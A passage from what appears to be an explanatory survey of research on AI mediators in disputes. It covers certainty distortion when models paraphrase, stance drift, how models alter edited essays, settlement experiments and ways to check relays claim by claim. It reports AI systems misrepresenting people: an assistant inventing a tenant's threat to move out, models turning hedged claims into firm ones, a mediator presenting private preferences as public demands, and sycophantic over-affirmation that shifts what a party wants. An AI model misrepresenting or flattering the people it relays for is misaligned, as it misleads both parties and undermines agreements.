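| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues | Judge whether a hinted claim is true | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, and models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Classify comments in a debate | GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models, several Llama models, a DeepSeek-trained Llama |

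The table doesn't include the flagship models of autumn 2026. They may well do better, since Gemini-3.5-Flash missed far fewer hints than older models and GPT-5.2-chat gave fewer unfaithful answers than GPT-4.1. But a model that catches more hints could also infer more hints that aren't there, and nobody has measured both kinds of error in the newest models.

The tests also rely on outsiders to decide what a speaker meant, and none of these researchers asked the original speakers. Lee, by contrast, may know from years of emails that Dana always sounds worn out in winter, and Dana could say whether the last sentence was about moving.

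## Does rewording by a language model change a person's position?

A mediator that passes on only what Dana said still has to reword some of it, at least to change "I have paid" to "Dana has paid". Rewording is safe only if the mediator can do it without changing the message's meaning.

The assistant's claim that Dana would move out was partly an unsupported inference, but it also left out Dana's "I'm not sure". That kind of omission can happen even when the model's task is only to restate a sentence. A change of meaning caused by rewording is called paraphrase drift, and small changes can add up when several assistants reword the same message in turn.

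### Measuring how certain a text sounds

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied certainty distortion, which occurs when a model asked to reword a text without changing its meaning makes it sound more or less certain. In one of their examples, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possible causes. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased this to say that the disease was the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had merely suggested.

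To define the measure, let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, from 0 to 1. If the original is *x*ₒ and the model's version is *x*ₘ, the change is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ).

A positive δ means the model made the text sound more certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ isn't zero, and it splits into the shares that sound more certain and less certain after rewording.

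Scoring each text separately didn't work well. An older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore showed GPT-5.4-mini both texts at once, without revealing which was the original, and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. It could call one text clearly or slightly more confident, or say there was no clear difference. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it picked a different text each time, the researchers counted a tie, and if its answers differed only in strength, they used the weaker one.

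They then compared this judge with 129 people, each of whom rated 20 pairs. The people often disagreed with one another, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to how readers in general will take a sentence, but a less reliable guide to how Lee will.

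The judge also reports some differences that may not exist. In trials with an earlier version of its instructions, it detected 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain.

### How often models change it

Five models reworded 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

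| Model | Paraphrasing a scientific finding | Rewriting it for a newspaper | Paraphrasing an X-ray sentence | Simplifying it for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

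These rates include slight changes. If we count only clear changes, the newspaper rates drop to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The researchers also told the models to avoid copying phrases when they paraphrased scientific findings, but a mediator has no reason to avoid copying. The models didn't get this instruction for the X-ray sentences, where the rates were lower, though those sentences were also of a different kind.

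Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty roughly equally often on scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty in X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than a confident one, so Belem and colleagues also compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain findings sound firmer, but weakened only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Dana's last sentence is mostly a hedge, so a model may well make it sound firmer.

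Newspaper style explains part of the problem. When a study said that its results "provide evidence" for a treatment, Claude Haiku wrote that "Scientists have discovered" it. Human journalists who had covered the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is rough because they weren't following the same instructions.

Shortening a text also tends to make it sound more certain, because "may" and "possibly" are easy words to cut. But several models made about half of the newspaper sentences they reworded sound more certain even when the new sentence was within a word of the original length, so a mediator can't solve the problem just by writing longer summaries.

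Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the newspaper sentences, clearly fewer than Haiku, but it changed the certainty in 27.4% of the X-ray paraphrases, about the same as Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the newspaper sentences, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers didn't test the flagship models of autumn 2026.

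Models also paraphrased or summarized whole academic abstracts, which are closer to a long letter from a tenant. The certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims changed, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. However, nobody has checked the judge against human readers for this task.

### Rewording a rewording

A message in a dispute may pass through several assistants. One summarizes Dana's email for the letting agent, another shortens the agent's note, and a third adds it to Lee's morning digest.

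Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first pass, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain with further passes. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Claude Haiku had made 20% of the X-ray sentences firmer after one pass and 40% after five.

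After five passes, 40% of sentences sounded more certain than the original, which is less than we might expect. If every pass had a 20% chance of making a sentence firmer, regardless of what happened before, and no sentence ever changed back, then 80% of sentences would remain unchanged after the first pass, 64% after the second (0.8 × 0.8), and about 33% after all five (0.8⁵). The other 67% or so would sound more certain than the original. The actual figure of 40% means that a quarter of the sentences left unchanged by the first pass shifted during the next four, which is only about 7% per pass.

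At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, but we can't tell which from the totals. Some sentences may be much more vulnerable than others. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they sounded certain, and a model can do little to strengthen a sentence like "The right lung is clear." In the extreme case, suppose this half never shifts. Then the first-pass rate of 20% overall is 40% in the other half, and after five passes 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of that half will have shifted. This is 46% of all sentences, which isn't far from the observed 40%.

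Alternatively, a model may change a sentence less once it is in the model's own style. Some sentences may also have returned to their original level of certainty, although Belem and colleagues found that this was rare among those that had become firmer.

Repeated rewording is still unsafe despite the shortfall. If the first explanation is mostly right, plain statements pull the average down, and a hedged sentence like Dana's is much more than 40% likely to become firmer. The count also misses further changes to a sentence that has already become firmer. If "could" becomes "may" and then "are", the count rises only at the first change.

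A long chain of rewordings can make tentative text firmer and overconfident text milder. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each one to share the important parts with the next. They started with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to wildly overconfident. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4.

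If the same thing happened in a dispute, the assistant would misrepresent both sides. Dana's doubt would sound more like a decision, and Lee's "I'm not buying a boiler this year" would sound more like an opening offer. Dana might then hold out for a boiler that Lee doesn't intend to buy.

Few messages will pass through 100 assistants, but a news article in the same experiment lost its hedges within the first few steps. Some of this loss comes from selection rather than rewording, because a model that has to pass on "the important parts" may omit hedges. A mediator can keep these losses from building up by writing each new summary from Dana's original message.

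### Instructions and settings

Belem and colleagues found that distortion increased by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, when models always picked the most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random. Most of the additional changes made the text more certain.

Instructions helped more. The researchers first told the models to preserve the meaning of the scientific findings, then added an instruction not to make anything up, and finally one to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper sentences. The third instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

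That balance is useful to someone who reads thousands of reworded findings and cares about the overall impression, but not to Dana, who has only one message. About four in ten sentences still came out firmer or weaker than they should have.

In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien et al., 2026), a model wrote a short argument for a given position on a debate topic, and a fresh copy of the model read the argument and said what the position was. This resembles a dispute in which Dana's assistant writes a message and Lee's assistant interprets it. Mild positions usually came back as strong ones. When GPT-5.4 argued for "agree", the second copy recovered that position only 15% of the time. It recovered "agree strongly" almost every time that was the starting position. Asking a model to check its work may help.

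GPT-5.4 preserved 59% of positions overall. The share rose to 78% when the researchers gave it more time to reason and asked it to compare its answer with the intended position, as an impartial reviewer would.

The models wrote these arguments from scratch, which gives them more freedom than rewording does, and a paragraph that argues for something may seem to express more than mild agreement. But Liu and colleagues also asked nine people to read 100 of the arguments, all on whether to abandon AI. When GPT-5.4 had been told to disagree mildly, most readers recognized the disagreement as mild, but GPT-5.4 itself classified it as strong. So even if Dana's message is accurate when it reaches Lee, Lee's own assistant may exaggerate it.

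### Edits that change an argument

People also ask models to tidy up their own writing, and the edits can change more than how certain the writer sounds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar correction, a completion and an expansion.

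The researchers then used software that represents each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. The students' own revisions had moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in a single direction, into a region with no human-written essays.

One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added a condition, writing that "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently". It also reversed the student's reason. The student had said that the perks didn't outweigh the cons, but Haiku wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which is an argument for the cars.

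Most edits were probably less harmful than this one. The models had reason to change the substance of essays when the expert's comments called for it, as they often did. Without the comments, grammar corrections by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays only about a third as far. Large changes were also to be expected from the "minimal" edit, because its prompt was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, and from completing or expanding an essay, which requires adding to it. The best guide for a mediator is therefore the grammar correction without comments, which changed little on average. However, the change was measured over whole essays, and deleting a "perhaps" would barely affect such a measure.

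Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, offer more evidence that light edits do less harm. They had a model reword scientific claims, then asked 11 other models to check the claims against a table or figure. Correcting grammar and fluency had little effect on the verdicts. Four researchers also read 282 riskier rewrites, in which the model made a claim more persuasive, made it more cautious, or inserted a single word. They judged that 82% of these rewrites kept the claim's meaning, but only 75% of the persuasive ones did, even though the model was instructed to preserve it.

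Abdulhai and colleagues also found that in general revisions, the models removed 40 to 60% of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal. This matters in disputes. If an assistant changed "I have paid for two boiler repairs" to "The boiler has needed two repairs", the sentence would still be true, but Lee would no longer know that Dana had paid, which was her complaint.

A model can also leave a writer's essay without a position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 27 had the model write much of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher in this group than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

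They also felt their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. So when a mediator asks Dana to approve a draft, Dana may be happy with one that doesn't sound like Dana.

### "I'm not sure I can go on like this"

An assistant could reword Dana's last sentence in several ways.

| Rewording | What happens to Dana's meaning |
|---|---|
| "Dana isn't sure about being able to go on like this" | It stays the same |
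| "Dana can't go on like this" | The doubt becomes a certainty |
| "Dana can go on like this" | The doubt disappears and the meaning is reversed |
| "Dana has concerns about the situation" | Lee no longer learns that Dana may be unable to continue |
| "The current arrangement may not be sustainable" | The doubt survives, but it is about the arrangement instead of Dana |

The second and third rewordings are opposites, but both sound more certain than what Dana wrote, so a judge that checks only for confidence would put them in the same category. A good model is unlikely to produce the third, although Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes reversed a position when the argument contained a lot of negation.

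The fourth could do as much harm as the second. Lee may prepare for a tenant to leave after reading that Dana can't go on, but may put the email aside after reading that Dana has concerns.

### From X-rays to boilers

It is hard to say how often models would make such mistakes in real disputes. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort X-ray reports less than scientific findings because a report is about a particular patient, so the model has no familiar version of the claim to fall back on. Dana's boiler is also a particular case, but radiologists use a small set of standard hedges, whereas "I'm not sure I can go on like this" could express doubt, exhaustion or a polite warning. A model that is good at preserving "could represent pneumonia" may still mishandle a remark like that.

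The tendency to make hedged statements firmer appeared in both fields and in most of the models, so a mediator should expect it in disputes. The percentages are much less likely to apply there.

Developers have built tools that reword messages in conflicts, often to change their tone. *LLMediator* (2023) presents a system for online disputes that suggests less emotional versions of inflammatory messages, which the sender can accept, edit or reject. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a system that intervenes while couples argue by text and encourages them to use nonviolent communication, a method for expressing feelings and needs without blame.

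Dana might write "I'm sick of paying for your boiler" and a rewording tool might suggest "I'm finding the repair costs difficult". Dana can reject the suggestion, but must first notice that it leaves out whose boiler it is.

A check for changes in meaning can overlook this kind of softening. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote people's comments on strangers' personal disputes to make them sound more open to other views. A second model checked that each rewrite still blamed the same person about as strongly. By design, it didn't count added hedging as a change of verdict. This made sense for an experiment on tone, but the same check could let a mediator change Lee's "I won't pay" to "I'm not sure I can pay."

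*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, used in an experiment with AI agents playing a game of hidden roles. The researchers had a model reword the players' remarks and instructed it to preserve how certain each speaker was. Another model checked every rewrite. If a rewrite failed the check, the first model tried once more, and if that failed too, the other players received the speaker's original words. A mediator could do the same, and it could quote a sentence as short as Dana's from the start.

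## Does inferring unstated interests help disputes settle?

A mediator who works out what each side cares about can suggest deals that neither has thought of. If this helps more disputes settle, an occasional wrong guess may seem acceptable. For example, if an assistant misreads Dana a little but Dana and Lee still settle their dispute, many people would call that a success.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

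The refund experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* comes closest to testing this. James Hale and Jonathan Gratch had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and has refused a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

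Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and the rest had no mediator. In the AI-mediated disputes, GPT-5-mini rated the need for an intervention after each message, and GPT-5 wrote one if the rating was high enough.

| | AI mediator (55 disputes) | Human novice (50) | No mediator (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which one side walked away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
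| Share of opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | |
| Seller's negative emotion after an intervention | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change at points where the AI would have stepped in |

The AI mediator suggested far more trade-offs, and sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness. The result is therefore stronger evidence of less angry writing than of calmer sellers.

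The differences in settlement rates could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 800 disputes per group to reliably detect a gap of seven percentage points.

Hale and Gratch also looked at how good the deals were. Before the dispute, each seller had divided 100 points among the four issues. The researchers gave each side the points it had assigned to whatever it obtained, and counted a walkout as zero. How much two people can gain by trading depends on how differently they divide their points. If *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's lists of points, with the issues in the same order, the potential for trading is

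IP = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| |*s*|).

This value is 0 when both sides have the same priorities, and it rises as their priorities diverge. The last column of the table shows an invented seller who cares mainly about reputation.

| Issue | AI buyer | Average human seller | Invented seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 70 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 10 |
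| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 10 |

A seller with average priorities has an IP of only about 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. The invented seller has an IP of 0.59, and a good trade is easy to see. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer withdraws the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller gets 70.

As the potential for trading rose, sellers with an AI mediator did increasingly better than sellers with a human one. Both sides' combined points followed the same pattern, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis excluded disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator was better than having no mediator.

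The comparison between the AI and the novices is also weak evidence for *inferring* interests, because both could already see each side's preferences. The novices still rarely suggested a trade-off, so the difference was how readily the AI made proposals. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator recommends solutions instead of only helping people communicate.

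### What one message attributed

The AI mediator begins one message with "I'm hearing Buyer wants a full or partial refund" and adds that the buyer wants the seller's review changed or removed, "while Seller wants an apology and no refund". It then asks whether they would accept one of two deals. The buyer could return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews.

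"I'm hearing" implies that both sides said these things in the conversation. But the mediator had also seen their private scores, and the message doesn't show which source the mediator used. If the seller had never mentioned an apology, the mediator disclosed a private answer and made it sound like a public demand.

The words "full or partial" could also hurt the buyer. If the buyer had asked only for a full refund, the mediator has told the seller that the buyer would take less.

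The mediator's summary may also have missed what mattered to the seller. On average, sellers cared twice as much about getting the bad review removed as about an apology, but the summary mentions only the apology. This seller may have been unusual, but neither of the mediator's proposed deals includes the apology that, according to its summary, the seller wanted.

The mediator could have proposed both deals without telling either side what the other wanted. One of the human novices did this by asking, "Seller, maybe you would consider a refund if Buyer returned the item?" The seller agreed to a full refund, and the buyer agreed to return the jersey. This trade met both sides' practical interests, but the dispute still didn't settle because the seller resented the buyer's review and wanted an apology, which the buyer refused to give unless the seller admitted a mistake.

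### Observers' opinions of AI mediators

In an earlier study of the same quarrel, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human novice, without saying which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's. These observers had no stake in the dispute, and they judged whether a message was likely to help, not whether the parties would have agreed with how it described them.

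The researchers also had novices mediate 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the time when the novice intervened and 77% when the novice didn't, which is no real difference. When novices stepped in at about the same points as GPT-4o would have, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% when their timing was less similar. This doesn't show that the model's timing is good, because novices and the model both tend to stay silent in calm disputes, so their timing matches in disputes that are easier to settle anyway.

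*CC-Mediation* (2026), which tests mediation between people from different cultures, found that current models chose the right moment to intervene less than a third of the time.

### Preparing one side for a negotiation

A mediator who doesn't have people's scores has to find out what they want. Many mediators talk to each side before the first joint meeting, but *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of mediators had no substantive conversation of this kind in civil cases and 61% had none in family cases. An AI could have these conversations cheaply.

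In March 2026, McLaughlin pointed out that nobody had compared an AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. Bergen and Kraus have since compared the two on one task, preparation. They asked 38 students to imagine a conflict with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student spent eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. The system asked about the student's preferences while a separate part of it estimated, on five-point scales, how much the student cared about each issue and how the student felt about the negotiation.

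The AI's estimates were closer than the professionals', with an error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This error is the square root of the average squared miss. A mediator who was one point out on 37% of the ratings and exactly right on the rest would have an error of 0.61 (√0.37), and one who was one point out on 90% and exactly right on the rest would have an error of 0.95.

That is a considerable advantage, though it comes from one scenario and a small group of students. The AI could also keep asking the person questions, whereas an assistant that has only Dana's three sentences can't. And the AI estimated how much people cared, not what they would accept. An assistant could correctly rate the boiler's importance to Dana as five out of five and still not know whether Dana wants a replacement or a refund.

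The AI also agreed with the students too much. About 36.6% of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. Students rated the issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points on average, but less important after talking to a professional, by 0.36 points.

Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. They also made the system check each message more strictly before sending it. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. Students' confidence in negotiating still rose, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly.

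An AI mediator that agrees too much with a person can change the position it is supposed to report. If Dana says a new boiler would be nice and the mediator replies that this is completely reasonable, Dana may start to think of it as a demand. A report that Dana wants a new boiler would then be accurate, but only because the mediator had encouraged Dana to want one.

After each conversation, the system wrote a one-page report for a human mediator. Its instructions were to rank the person's preferences, separate "non-negotiable points" from areas of flexibility, and suggest compromises. It had to sort the person's wishes this way even if the person never called anything non-negotiable. If it wrongly listed Dana's boiler as non-negotiable, the mediator might give up on a refund that Dana would gladly have accepted.

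Nobody evaluated these reports or compared them with what the students had said, and the procedure doesn't include having the students check them. Bergen and Kraus warn that such summaries may misrepresent a party's interests, and they plan to have trained mediators assess them. The study also ended before any negotiation, so it can't show whether the AI's better estimates lead to better agreements.

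### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement is older and concerns political opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes statements a group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for discussion. Groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

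1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds an election using these predicted votes.
3. The group members rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in the light of the criticisms. The members rank the new versions and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

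The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, a member of each group wrote a statement to compete with the machine's and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the three main experiments, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time.

Group members also moved closer together. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator.

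The system offers better evidence for inference than the jersey experiment does, because it had to predict what each person would accept. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. But the system used its predictions only to choose a draft. It never told the group what any member wanted, and the members could reject or criticize the result.

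Tessler and Bakker's team also checked whether the statements reflected minority opinions, using software that places texts on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights suggest that the statements didn't underrepresent the minority side, but a statement can give each side its due weight and still get a particular person's reasons wrong. Outside readers saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

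In two-thirds of discussions, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had started with. In the other third, they preferred their original words. This would be a problem if someone quoted the statement as the view of each member, but it is not a criticism of the statement as a summary of the group's view.

McLaughlin adds that the people who wrote the competing statements weren't professional mediators and that summarizing opinions isn't the same as mediating a dispute. The people in these groups had no claims against each other to settle, such as a demand for a refund.

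Critics have also questioned whether consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. In the same survey, Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI mediator for every settlement may end up with one that describes both sides as more flexible than they are.

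Tessler and Evans's team warn in their later paper that the model may misread people who express themselves less clearly or don't write standard English, and that a statement based on a thousand opinions might include views that nobody holds. They suggest showing people the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides some evidence of uneven treatment. Its participants were Americans who gave their opinions on tariffs and on AI, and said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else.

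Other developers want to reduce participants' work. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and explores delegating the discussion to AI representatives. But reading and writing are also how people notice when a system has misunderstood them.

### How it feels to be paraphrased

A mediator might also help people settle by making them feel understood. Seehausen, Kazzer and colleagues (*Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing*, 2012) interviewed 20 people about a real conflict with someone close to them, such as a partner, roommate or neighbour. The interviewer, an experienced mediator, asked ten questions. After half of the answers she summarized what had happened, how the person felt and why, and what seemed important to them, and after the rest she silently took notes.

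People felt less bad after a paraphrase than after note-taking, with average ratings of −0.55 and −0.93 on a scale from −4 to 4. They also spoke slightly more quietly when they answered the next question. But their hearts beat faster while they listened to a paraphrase, at about 90 beats a minute instead of 83. Seehausen and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase makes people concentrate on a painful feeling, which may help them deal with it.

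Although these paraphrases included inferences about feelings and needs, the study offers only limited support for mediators who go beyond a person's words. The interviewer checked every paraphrase with the person, as in looping, and the other side of the conflict wasn't there to hear a mistake. The comparison was with silence, so the benefit may also have come from being asked, or just from being spoken to.

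The effect may be weaker when the listener is a machine. McLaughlin cites research in which AI-written responses made people feel heard, but much less so once they knew a machine had written them.

Passing a paraphrase of someone's view on to other people can make that person feel worse. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which group members who disagreed with the majority could send their views to an AI privately. The AI paraphrased their views, added its own arguments to hide who had written what, and posted the result. These members took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority tended to discount the messages because they came from an AI, which left the dissenting members feeling ignored.

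A fuller report on this research, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), adds that senior members noticed the AI's messages shifting with the group's consensus instead of holding a clear position. If an AI moves a dissenter's view closer to the majority's each time it restates it, the dissenter loses the argument without having conceded anything.

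*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes a workshop in which 12 students acted out a disagreement and found that an AI mediator made it easier to give way. The disagreement was scripted, so they lost nothing by giving way. The paper recommends that people keep control over how their private reflections become public statements.

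### How a false statement can produce an agreement

A mediator can produce any of these outcomes while misrepresenting someone's position, and the misrepresentation may even persuade people to settle. If Dana has never threatened to leave, but the assistant tells Lee that Dana will move out unless Lee buys a boiler, Lee may order one the same afternoon. A researcher would then record a settlement, a calmer tenant and perhaps a high score for both sides.

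Scores like those in the jersey experiment might not reveal the mistake, because they measure what people obtained, not what the mediator said about them. The scores are also based on the priorities people stated beforehand, which had often changed by the end.

An agreement based on a false statement can fail after both parties accept it. Suppose the assistant infers that Dana cares most about reliable heating and Lee about avoiding a large bill this year. It tells Lee that Dana will keep paying for small repairs if Lee replaces the boiler in the spring, but it tells Dana only that Lee will replace the boiler then. Both say yes. In November the boiler breaks down again and the plumber charges £90. Based on what the assistant told them, Lee expects Dana to pay and Dana expects Lee to pay, so each accuses the other of breaking their agreement.

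They could have prevented this by reading and signing the same list of terms, but that wouldn't reveal a mistake about *why* someone agreed. Suppose Lee signs because of Dana's supposed threat to leave, and a month later Dana mentions never having considered moving. The terms haven't changed, but Lee now thinks Dana got a boiler by bluffing. Lee may put off installing it, or refuse Dana's next request even if it is reasonable.

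Dana could be the one who is disappointed. If the assistant reported only an interest in reliable heating, Dana may accept a new boiler out of tiredness without mentioning the cost of the repairs. When Dana brings up the money in January, Lee will think the matter was closed.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of "Surface-level Consensus" when AI agents act out legal disputes. Simulated parties don't have to live with their agreements, so the finding is at most a reason to watch for the same pattern in real disputes.

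A wrong guess doesn't always do harm. Dana might be delighted with a boiler she hadn't thought to request, and a mediator who openly proposes it as an idea hasn't misrepresented anyone. Researchers would have to follow people for months to find out how often agreements based on wrong guesses fall apart. The sellers in the jersey experiment never dealt with the buyer again, and Tessler and Evans's team call it an open question whether people will stand by what they endorsed through an AI mediator if they haven't learned to trust one another. McLaughlin argues that if feeling genuinely heard helps an agreement last, we can't judge whether AI mediation works by counting settlements.

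## How to test whether a person has been represented fairly

Researchers have to test directly whether a mediator represented both people fairly, because a settlement doesn't show that. They can compare the mediator's version of a message with the original, ask the person it describes whether it is fair, ask the same of people who share that person's view, or ask the recipient what they now believe the person's position is. The same version can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

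### Checking a relay claim by claim

The most direct method is to split the relay into separate claims and compare each one with the original. Each claim gets one of five labels:

- *Stated*: the party said it, in these words or in others with the same meaning.
- *Entailed*: it must be true if what the party said is true.
- *Implied*: the party didn't say it, but a reasonable reader in the recipient's place would think the party was hinting at it.
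- *Strengthened*: the party said something weaker.
- *Unsupported*: it may be a plausible guess, but the message doesn't establish it.

The checker then goes through the original and lists whatever the relay leaves out. The assistant's first summary of Dana's message made four claims.

| Claim in the summary | What it rests on in Dana's message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has paid for two repairs since March | "I have paid for two boiler repairs since March" | Stated |
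| The neighbours have had their boilers replaced | "Some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced" | Strengthened |
| Dana wants a replacement | The neighbours' boilers, mentioned straight after the repairs | Implied |
| Dana will move out otherwise | "I'm not sure I can go on like this" | Unsupported |

The list of omissions has one entry, Dana's "I'm not sure".

Dana stated only one of the summary's four claims, so the summary scores 25%, or 50% if implied claims count as correct. Whether they should count depends on what a mediator may pass on, so a checker should publish the label for each claim as well as the total. The total also depends on how finely the checker divides the text. If "Dana has paid for repairs", "there were two repairs" and "both were since March" are separate claims, then three out of six are stated, and the score without implied claims rises from 25% to 50% for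 the same summary.

A percentage also gives the mistake about the neighbours the same weight as the invented ultimatum. It is more useful to separately count the strengthened and unsupported claims about what a party wants, will do or will accept, because these impute a commitment. The summary has one such claim, about moving out.

"Implied" is the hardest label to apply. Macagno and Walton take a test from the courts under which a speaker implies only what all the reasonable readings have in common. By that test, Dana implied only that Lee should do something, so a checker would mark the claim about a replacement as strengthened. Even trained people disagree about simpler questions. The two linguists who worked for Ferracane and colleagues marked unsupported passages in summaries, and their agreement was 67%, where 100% would mean they marked exactly the same passages.

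This method can also miss a misleading selection of accurate claims, because a list of omissions doesn't show how much each one changes Lee's impression. No comparison of texts can establish whether Dana wanted a boiler or a refund.

### Automatic checkers

Checking by hand is slow, so Ferracane and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors that the linguists had marked. They tried two older kinds of checker. An entailment checker estimates whether the summary's claims follow from the conversation. A question-answering checker turns the summary into questions, answers them from the conversation and compares those answers with the summary.

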